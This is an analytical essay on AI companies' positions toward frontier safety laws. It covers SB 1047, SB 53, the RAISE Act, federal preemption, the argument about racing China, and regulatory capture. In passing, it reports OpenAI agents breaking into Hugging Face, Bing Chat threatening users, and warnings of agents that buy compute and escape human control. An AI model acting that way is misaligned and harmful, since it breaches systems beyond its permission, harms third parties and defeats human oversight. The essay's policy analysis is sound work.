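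Legislators who do not know which safeguards work must therefore choose between a specific rule that may be wrong and a vague one that leaves developers unsure what it requires. A law that requires only a published plan avoids most of this problem, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. But the plan may be poor, and the threat of a fine for breaking it gives a developer some reason to promise little.

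### What Dean Ball expected

Ball is a useful test of the reply because he takes fast progress seriously and has still opposed most attempts to regulate AI. But he was not predicting imminent AGI when he fought SB 1047. In his August 2024 essay, he called AI's trajectory "radically uncertain". He wrote that a world in which the bill made sense might arrive the next month or in ten years, and that it was not obvious that it would arrive at all. He believed policy should react to known facts, and promised to change his views if new evidence appeared.

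It appeared within about a month, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball told the podcast 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he had learned from the model how quickly capabilities were going to rise. This was one reason he supported SB 53. Another was that he and the backers of SB 1047 had come to understand each other better. By then he had also spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

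In the same interview he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, and thought that AI robustly better than humans at all cognitive tasks was on course to arrive in five to ten years, perhaps a little longer. Yet he considered most proposals for governing AI premature. Ball gave two arguments for this combination of views, which critics call inconsistent.

One argument for waiting is that early rules are hard to undo and shape everything that follows. Ball gave the example of AI systems that keep learning new skills after training. Developers might achieve this by giving a model an enormous working memory, which would require little change to the rules. Or they might build a model that keeps rewriting its own parameters as it works, which would pose a very different set of risks. A law that assumed one design could be badly wrong if developers chose the other.

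Ball also argues that legislating requires more confidence than investing. He said he would bet on his forecast in financial markets, but that being 60 or 70 percent confident was not enough to recommend policies that affect many people. If he is right, a company can raise money on a forecast of AGI and still say that the forecast is too uncertain to base a law on. But the confidence that a law requires should also depend on what happens without it. People insure their houses, for example, even against fires they think are very unlikely.

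The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, objected that a government that waits for the last possible moment may miss it. Passing rules a little early also gives officials a chance to see how they work and improve them. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Ball's exceptions include transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, because they help in almost any future. Ball has also worked with Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who supported SB 1047, on a proposal for four such requirements, which they discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*.

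By September 2026 Ball was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and his tone had changed. He warned of AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond human control, and wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act" (Axios). He also apologized for describing such dangers more mildly in public than he and his colleagues did in private, explaining that in 2024 and 2025 people who acknowledged any serious risk from AI were labeled "doomers". He may therefore have understated his fears in his essay on SB 1047.

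None of this is evidence that OpenAI contradicted itself. Ball criticized SB 1047 long before he worked there. Ball (2026) launched his team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age*, which carried a note that the post reflected his own views and not necessarily the company's.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Five days before Newsom's veto, 17 researchers made a more academic version of this reply in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, because otherwise a major law might do more harm than good. They did not say what makes a policy highly committal, so it is unclear how much of SB 1047 their argument applies to.

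They thought much more powerful and risky models were likely in the near future, and asked for early warning systems and more transparency from developers. They also wanted researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint of policy responses to possible events, such as a model showing a particular dangerous capability. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive could still agree on what should happen if a model reaches a certain capability. A company that really expects AGI soon but finds today's bills premature should like this idea, because it could accept a strict rule now that would take effect only once there was evidence of the danger.

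Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch.

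They also printed three anonymous quotations and invited readers to guess which came from the debate over AI. One was from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change and one from a 2024 letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress. The quotations sound alike, but by 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and in 2024 there was no comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe. The comparison shows that industries with something to lose tend to ask for more research and that legislators should be wary when they do, but it cannot show that the request is wrong in this case. They also complained that five of the 17 researchers had business affiliations that the researchers' statement did not disclose, which is another reason to be wary but does not show that the request is wrong.

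Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label produces information.

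They list 15 process rules and related measures that a government could adopt without settling which risks are real, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases was a substantive rule, and the argument from immature science has some force against it. The bill's protocols, audits and whistleblower protections were process rules. The laws that California, New York and Illinois went on to enact consist almost entirely of process rules, so not knowing which safeguards work is hardly a reason for a company to oppose them. Audits are the most debatable case. Ball thought in 2024 that ideas about auditing AI developers were still too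 new for a state to create a market for such audits. Illinois made the auditor's job easier by requiring audits to check only compliance.

Opponents can also argue that process rules lead to stricter ones. Ball wrote that SB 1047 was "clearly setting the stage for future regulation". Casper and colleagues answer that if legislators go further, it will be because they found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a good answer to companies that say they object to rules because evidence is lacking.

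The two camps have since moved closer together. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts prepared for Newsom after the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count prediction, modeling and simulation as evidence alongside harms already observed. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in Lofgren's letter. A month later, 20 scholars, including Bommasani and several others who had signed the 2024 statement, argued in *Science* that policy should speed up the production of evidence, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025).

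### When acting a year early pays

A simple calculation shows how much a short forecast can prove. Suppose a legislature can pass a crude rule now or a better one in a year. Passing the crude rule now protects the public for one extra year, which is worth doing if

**q × r × H > D**

where

- q is the chance that the danger arrives in that extra year
- r is the share of the harm that the rule would prevent
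- H is the size of the harm
- D is the extra cost of having the cruder rule.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and H is $100 billion throughout.

| Case | q | r | Expected benefit (q × r × H) | D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long forecast | 1% | 10% | $100 million | $200 million | Wait |
| Short forecast | 10% | 10% | $1 billion | $200 million | Act now |
| Short forecast, ineffective rule | 10% | 1% | $100 million | $200 million | Wait |
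| Short forecast, costly rule | 10% | 10% | $1 billion | $2 billion | Wait |

Switching from the long forecast to the short one changes only q, but that is enough to reverse the decision here. A company that puts q at 10 percent and accepts the other numbers cannot call the rule too early, though it can still argue that the rule is ineffective (a claim about r) or too costly (a claim about D). Acting now is worthwhile only if q is greater than D ÷ (r × H). That threshold is 2 percent for a moderately effective, inexpensive rule and 200 percent for an ineffective, costly one. Because q cannot exceed 100 percent, no forecast could justify passing the second rule early.

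A company might add that a short forecast also lowers r, because tests go out of date sooner when the technology changes quickly. That is possible, but with q at 10 percent and D at $200 million, r would have to fall from 10 percent to below 2 percent for waiting to be the better choice.

The value of q is easy to overstate. If a company is certain that AGI will arrive in the next five years and thinks each year is equally likely, the chance for any one year is 20 percent, and q is lower unless AGI is certain to be dangerous as soon as it arrives. Laws also take time to take effect, so the extra year of protection is later than the coming year. If Illinois had passed its law a year earlier on the same schedule, its audits would have begun in January 2027, and the extra year would have been 2027.

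Some supporters of regulation would say that H could be human extinction, which would make the benefit enormous for any r above zero. One possible answer is Ball's fear that bad rules could help cause the outcome they are meant to prevent, for example by crippling open-source AI and so concentrating power in a few companies. In that case r would be negative, and a shorter forecast would make the rule look worse. But Ball also told 80,000 Hours that he did not know whether open-source AI would be a safeguard or a terrible idea, so his fear is too uncertain to settle the matter either way.

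D depends mostly on how long the crude rule lasts. It is small if the legislature replaces the rule after a year, but could be very large if the rule stays in force for decades. New York's quick rewrite of its RAISE Act shows that a legislature can move fast, but it is weak evidence about how legislatures usually behave, because the governor had insisted on the changes before signing.

The formula also omits the benefit that Casper and colleagues care about most, which is what people learn from a rule. If V is the value of that information, acting early is worthwhile when q × r × H + V is greater than D. Take a disclosure law that directly prevents only 1 percent of the harm and costs $20 million in extra paperwork. If q is 1 percent, the direct benefit is $10 million, which alone doesn't justify passing the law early. If the information is worth $30 million, it justifies passing the law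 early even when q is zero, so the case for the law doesn't depend on any forecast of AGI.

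## The second reply: state laws conflict and rules would help China

A company can believe that AGI is close and dangerous, and that people know enough to write a useful safety rule, and still oppose a state bill. It might think that a state is the wrong government to write the rule, or that the rule would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Both views are consistent with predicting that AGI is close. That prediction even strengthens the argument about China, because a small delay matters more near the end of a race.

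### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI used both arguments in its August 21, 2024 letter to Wiener. It asked for federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws" (OpenAI 2024). "Patchwork" is the industry's word for state laws that differ on the same subject. One reason it gave was that experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are scarce and would be spread too thinly if states competed with federal agencies for them. OpenAI also compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which the federal government mostly regulates. It left some subjects to the states, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

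Wiener answered the same day. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He said that if California had followed OpenAI's reasoning, it would never have passed its data privacy law and Californians would have no protection for their data, Silicon Republic reported. He also argued that the bill would strengthen national security by making companies test their products thoroughly, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

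Wiener's complaint that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision is less damaging than it sounds, because a company can object to a state making a rule without finding fault with the rule itself. He also overstated OpenAI's position when he said it had acknowledged that the bill's core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". OpenAI had written only that it supported the bill's goal and the intent behind some of its provisions. But if OpenAI objected only to California making the rules, it should have been willing to accept similar duties from the federal government.

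### What OpenAI asked Washington for

Less than seven months later, the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, replied that the American industry was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030. He wrote that computers used to need about 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark but now needed one or two, and that OpenAI saw no reason for this trend to stop soon.

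Lehane then proposed a federal scheme that companies could join "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Members would keep the government informed about the risks and abilities of their models. In return they would get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. He conceded in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state laws.

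This is better evidence for the critics than the 2024 letter. OpenAI had argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. Now it was asking the federal government to stop states from regulating them, without proposing a binding safety duty to replace the state rules. Lehane did include among OpenAI's principles that developers should follow common-sense safety standards and be "held accountable when they don't". But under a voluntary scheme, a company that stayed out would lose only the benefits of membership.

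Even so, Lehane called safety rules burdensome and said they would help China, but he never called them premature. The submission therefore supports the complaint about timing less than the complaint that OpenAI says it wants regulation but resists actual rules.

### The campaign for preemption

That summer, Congress took up a much blunter measure, a budget bill provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without creating a federal safety law to replace them. Supporters cut the period to five years in search of a compromise, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In November, members of Congress considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, but that did not produce a law either.

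President Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he made both arguments, warning of "50 different regulatory regimes" and of a race with adversaries. The order does the following:

- It tells the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- It threatens states that have "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money.
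- It tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- It asks the president's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, but tells them to leave alone state laws on child safety and on the states' own use of AI.

The order's only example of a bad state law is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which concerned discrimination by automated systems. It doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The disclosure standard would matter most to frontier developers, because California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

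The order did not stop the frontier laws. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed in July. Federal pressure may have had more effect elsewhere. By the middle of 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, though ten of the remaining states were still in session. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggested that federal efforts might have reduced the number of states passing laws without greatly reducing the number of laws. Colorado replaced its act with a milder one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. But its legislators had been trying to soften the act since 2025, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

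As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission had asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, such as Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission had no authority to override them.

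The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's 2025 proposal, it would give the public something in return for preempting state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, lists yearly audits for large developers, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a power for the commerce secretary to issue emergency orders suspending a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not impose their own requirements for audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill is meant to preempt.

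In November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption," which would override weaker state laws but let stricter ones stand. The public would keep the protections it already has, but companies would not get the single rule they have asked for, because any state could still go further.

### How bad the patchwork is

Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states by March 2025. The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden because most fail. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, or about one in eight, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. In 2024 they introduced 634 and enacted 99.

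Most of the laws that did pass have little to do with AI developers. An earlier count, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), sorted the 136 laws enacted by late November:

| What the laws do | Number |
|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes | 65 |
| Govern only the public sector's use of AI | 19 |
| Impose no mandate, for example by creating a study group | 26 |
| Impose a mandate on private developers or businesses that use AI | 26 |

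Only four of the last 26 put broad duties on developers, and only SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York had added a second such law by the end of the year. A frontier developer that said 781 safety laws were coming would have overstated the number by a factor of several hundred.

The complaint is fairer for small companies that sell AI products. State legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, many of them about chatbots and children. Engine, a startup advocacy group, says in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. OpenAI runs a chatbot, so it has this problem too. But preempting frontier safety laws would leave much of the patchwork in place. The FRONTIER Act would not affect state laws that protect minors or most rules on how businesses use AI, and Trump's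 order also exempts child safety from the preemption law it calls for.

The three frontier laws are already similar. They share the same computing and revenue thresholds, and these are the main differences:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Ownership filings with a state agency | No | Yes | Yes |
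| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Nothing in the table forces a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, hires an auditor for Illinois, files its ownership details in two states and protects whistleblowers everywhere would satisfy all three laws on these points, though it would duplicate some paperwork. The laws could also diverge as legislatures amend them, which is a better argument for a federal law than their current differences.

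### The cost estimates and who produced them

Business groups have published much larger numbers. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warned that state AI rules could cause the country to lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in economic output by 2030. The Chamber took another group's projection of how Colorado's discrimination law would affect productivity in that state and applied it to the whole country. It therefore estimated the effect of every state having the same strict law, not the effect of conflicting state laws. Colorado has since replaced that law, before it was due to take effect.

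A technology trade association went further in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). It calculated that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Take a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035.
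2. Count the whole increase as a result of preemption.
3. Multiply the increase for each year by 17.3 percent, the usual federal share of GDP.

The second step wrongly assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if states kept their laws. If those laws held back a tenth of AI's growth, the same method would give about $56 billion. The other $39 billion is savings on federal contracts. That estimate depends on uniform rules raising the use of AI by 20 percent at firms that sell professional services to the government. The association did not derive that figure from any state law.

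California has commissioned its own study from economists at a consultancy and a state university, according to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, but that study covers privacy rules on cybersecurity and automated decisions. None of these estimates measures what SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 costs a frontier developer. Anthropic's 2024 remark that its safety policy had been a reasonable burden is more relevant, though Anthropic wrote that policy itself.

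### Waiting for Congress

Preferring federal rules is a reason to reject a state law only if a federal law will arrive in time. More than two years after OpenAI's letter, Congress has not passed one. Saunders told the Senate in September 2024 that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. On that timeline, a country that followed OpenAI's advice would have spent over two-thirds of the time before AGI without a binding rule.

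Suppose Congress has a 25 percent chance of passing a frontier safety law in any given year. The chance that it passes none in three years is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. Over 20 years it is about 0.3 percent. Waiting for Congress is therefore a large risk for someone who expects AGI in three years, but not for someone who expects it in 20. The 25 percent is only an illustration, but a company that expects AGI soon needs to think the chance is much higher before it can treat "leave it to Congress" as a safety policy.

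The FRONTIER Act would also start slowly. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. After it passed, officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and the licensing rules for outside assessors.

State laws do not prevent a federal law, and they may even have helped lawmakers draft one. In June 2026, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsors released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum showed that it took much of its approach to frontier safety from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company that wants uniform rules could also ask states to copy one another's laws, as OpenAI began to do in 2026.

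The companies' one fair answer is that state laws create offices and supporters that make it harder for Congress to override them later. Trahan's turn to floor preemption suggests this is happening. Safety advocates worry instead that Congress will override state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance. That draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, about the time until AGI in the shortest forecasts.

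### The race with China

The argument about China applies to federal rules as well as state ones. An American rule binds American developers. If Chinese developers ignore it, they catch up, and the most powerful AI may end up with a government the rule does not bind. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* against SB 1047 made this argument and added that the bill would stop businesses from building AI that could protect people from dangerous models developed elsewhere. Lehane said state laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, which is surely true.

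Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it more starkly in September 2026, after several AI researchers called for a slower pace. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

A short forecast makes this fear more reasonable. A rule that delays American developers by three months takes up about 1 percent of a 20-year race but 8 percent of a three-year race, and the shorter race leaves them less time to recover. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. If this continues, a small lead at the right moment could become a large one.

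But if AGI is near, an accident is also more likely, because there is less time to learn how to control the technology. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Faster progress raises the risks of both delaying and not delaying, so a company cannot decide which risk should take priority from its forecast alone.

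The earlier calculation of when to act a year early can include this. Passing the crude rule now is worthwhile if

**q × r × H > D + s × W**

where s is the amount by which the rule raises the chance that China reaches AGI first, and W is the harm if it does. The other letters have the same meanings as before. Take the short forecast from the earlier table, with an expected benefit of $1 billion and a D of $200 million. If losing the race would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe, at $100 billion, the rule is worthwhile as long as it raises China's chance by less than 0.8 percentage points. If losing would be ten times worse, which is closer to Bessent's view, the limit is 0.08 points.

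So people who dread a Chinese victory should accept only rules that hardly slow anyone down. If a rule does not affect the race, s is zero and it doesn't matter how terrible losing would be. The argument therefore depends on how much a particular law would slow American developers.

### How much the laws would slow anyone down

The three state laws would probably cause very little delay. They mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and Illinois also requires audits. A developer can publish the required report on a new model the day it releases the model, and it does not need the state's permission. A $3 million fine is 0.03 percent of the $10 billion that a company must have spent on AI over three years to fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

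Bessent was talking about a pause, which none of these laws requires. His argument is stronger against measures like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. A final order could last 90 days, and the commerce secretary could renew it after finding again that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could lose its lead as a result. But OpenAI had just paused parts of its own frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it evidently thought some dangers justified a delay even in a race.

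SB 1047 was a harder case than SB 53 because it could have kept a model off the market until the developer made it safer, which might have taken a long time if the developer did not know how. But it would have done so only if the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and releasing such a model first would not obviously help a country win a race.

Some safety rules might even slow China down. The frontier laws require large developers to explain how they will protect their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. If the rules lead to better security, s could be negative.

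The importance of a small delay also depends on the size of the American lead. Lehane warned in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown the lead to be narrow and shrinking, although he rated its R1 model's reasoning as at best on par with that of several American models. A narrow lead is a good reason to avoid long delays, but a publication duty in California would hardly erase it. Lehane's submission also proposed export controls to protect the lead, and the government can restrict what China buys without exempting American developers from safety duties.

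Chinese companies also have rules to follow. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, concedes that Beijing doesn't regulate lightly, but says that its advantage is a single national framework. If that is right, it supports uniform rules in the United States, including strict ones, rather than no rules.

### The predictions that companies would leave

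OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive people out of California, and quoted Lofgren's prediction that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". The bill covered any company doing business in the state, so incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted a developer. Withholding its models from California would have, but the developer would have lost its customers there.

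Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can check this prediction directly. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but it is much milder, so a developer that stayed in California under SB 53 might still have left under SB 1047. A departure wouldn't prove much by itself either, since companies move for many reasons, including taxes and housing costs. OpenAI's warning would have far better support if a developer withdrew its models from California and cited the law.

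OpenAI's threat over the EU's AI Act, which Saunders and Kokotajlo criticized, is also a weak test. They wrote in August 2024 that the company had not carried it out, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not begin to apply until a year later. Still, OpenAI was willing to make the threat before it knew what complying would cost.

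## The opposite accusation: companies that ask for rules want to shut out rivals

Some critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the companies that must follow them, often at the expense of smaller rivals. They see no contradiction when a company forecasts dangerous AI and then asks for regulation, because they think the company is using the forecast to frighten legislators into passing rules that only a large company can afford to follow.

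### Who makes the accusation

*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Altman's plea for regulation at a congressional hearing in May 2023 made many people suspicious. A year later, opponents of SB 1047 argued that the bill could leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies. The best-known opponents included LeCun and Andrew Ng, who founded the research team Google Brain. Ng told Goldman that some proposals for regulation were sensible and that he would love to see rules against nonconsensual deepfake pornography. LeCun, who did not expect AGI soon, would have seen a law against catastrophes from advanced AI as costly to startups and of little benefit.

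The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the argument in the most detail, in a letter to Wiener on August 2, 2024. SB 1047 then required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that large software companies had "armies of lawyers" for this, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It gave three reasons why the exemption for models that cost less than $100 million to train would not protect startups:

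- Many startups had already raised more than $100 million to train their models.
- The bill also covered people who modified someone else's large model, whatever they spent.
- The computing power used to train models was growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed limit would soon catch many more developers. Export controls written for the supercomputers of the 1990s would catch a modern smartphone.

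The complaint about modified models was fair, and the final bill covered only expensive modifications. The other two complaints are weaker. A startup that raises $100 million does not necessarily spend it all on computing for one model, and one that does can probably afford lawyers. The smartphone comparison is a fair objection to a threshold based on computing power, but SB 1047 also had a threshold in dollars, which becomes easier to stay under as computing gets cheaper.

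On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Newsom had signed SB 53 two weeks earlier, and Anthropic was the only major AI company that had openly backed it, The Decoder reported. Sacks was answering a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

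Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after he had left that job. He said that a federal agency for AI, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the offices that license American drivers, would leave models waiting for approval. He also wrote that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). This last objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because a rule that leaves two or three companies in control of the most powerful AI could be dangerous even if Amodei believes his own warnings.

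In September, Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly called for a pause in AI development. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). The companies usually answer that any company that slows down alone will fall behind.

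### What the companies stand to gain

The Associated Press looked into the companies' motives that month in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. The heads of both companies had just said their models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, in June they had published warnings, released their most powerful models and filed confidential paperwork for the share sales within about two weeks.

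Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to want public favor and to set the terms of their own safety protocols. The AP reported that the companies had used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious market leaders, which is a milder claim than Sacks's. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracted from present dangers, such as military AI that already helps kill people.

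Both companies answered. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Its July 2024 letter on SB 1047 supports this, and the company wrote it long before filing to sell shares. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, noted that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. A pause costs money and gives competitors time to catch up, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. But OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face break-in, when continuing would have looked reckless.

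The motives the AP described have little to do with shutting out rivals. A company can use warnings to impress investors or improve its image even if no law passes.

A week before the AP story, Earle (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some members of Congress suspected a power grab. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". But Earle also reported that Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, had campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom groups affiliated with Anthropic supported. Anthropic may still have its own plan to shut out rivals, but the spending is hard to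 reconcile with a plan shared by all the large companies.

### How capture would work

In the classic theory of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, established companies support strict rules such as licensing because the rules keep new competitors out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as any policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition includes rules that companies have made too weak.

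A company could capture AI policy in several ways:

- **Agenda-setting:** The company persuades legislators which dangers matter and what a solution looks like before anyone writes a bill. Some experts told Wei and colleagues that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments had this effect.
- **Drafting:** Legislators who know little about a technology ask the companies that build it for help, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains. A company can then propose its own existing practices as the legal standard. It has little to change, while its competitors have to catch up.
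- **Fixed compliance costs:** Some work, such as writing a safety framework, costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.
- **Revolving doors:** Officials take jobs in the industry and bring their contacts with them, or people from the industry take jobs in government. Cédric O, a former French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. Mistral was a young challenger asking for weaker rules, so this is not a case of an established company shutting out rivals.

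Fixed costs matter most to the accusation, and an example shows how an exemption affects them. Suppose complying with a law costs each company it covers $5 million a year. The largest company in the table has about the annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for in August 2026.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost if companies under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
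| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.008% |

The law could ruin the smallest company unless small companies are exempt. A company that has just outgrown the exemption would then bear the heaviest burden, and it may also be the most serious challenger to the leaders. It pays a share of its revenue about 100 times larger than the biggest company does, but that share is still less than 1 percent, which is unlikely to drive it out of business. A licensing rule could do more harm, because a startup with one product may run out of money while it waits for approval.

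### What Wei and colleagues found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. The experts disagreed about how much revolving doors had mattered so far, though some expected them to matter more once there were rules to enforce.

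Most of the experts feared that capture would leave AI rules too weak, or prevent them altogether. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was a problem. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their technology into successful businesses, so they were not trying to protect a market. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

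The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random. The remark about unsuccessful businesses is also badly out of date. Still, these experts studied industry influence and had no AI developer to defend, and few of them worried about the kind of capture that Sacks describes. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy at all.

Two later works suggest the same. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 signs of capture in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common kinds included claims that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz make this argument themselves. But the count measures only how often the argument appeared in those articles, and the argument may sometimes be correct. *A Framework for the Private Governance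 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because companies might capture it, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

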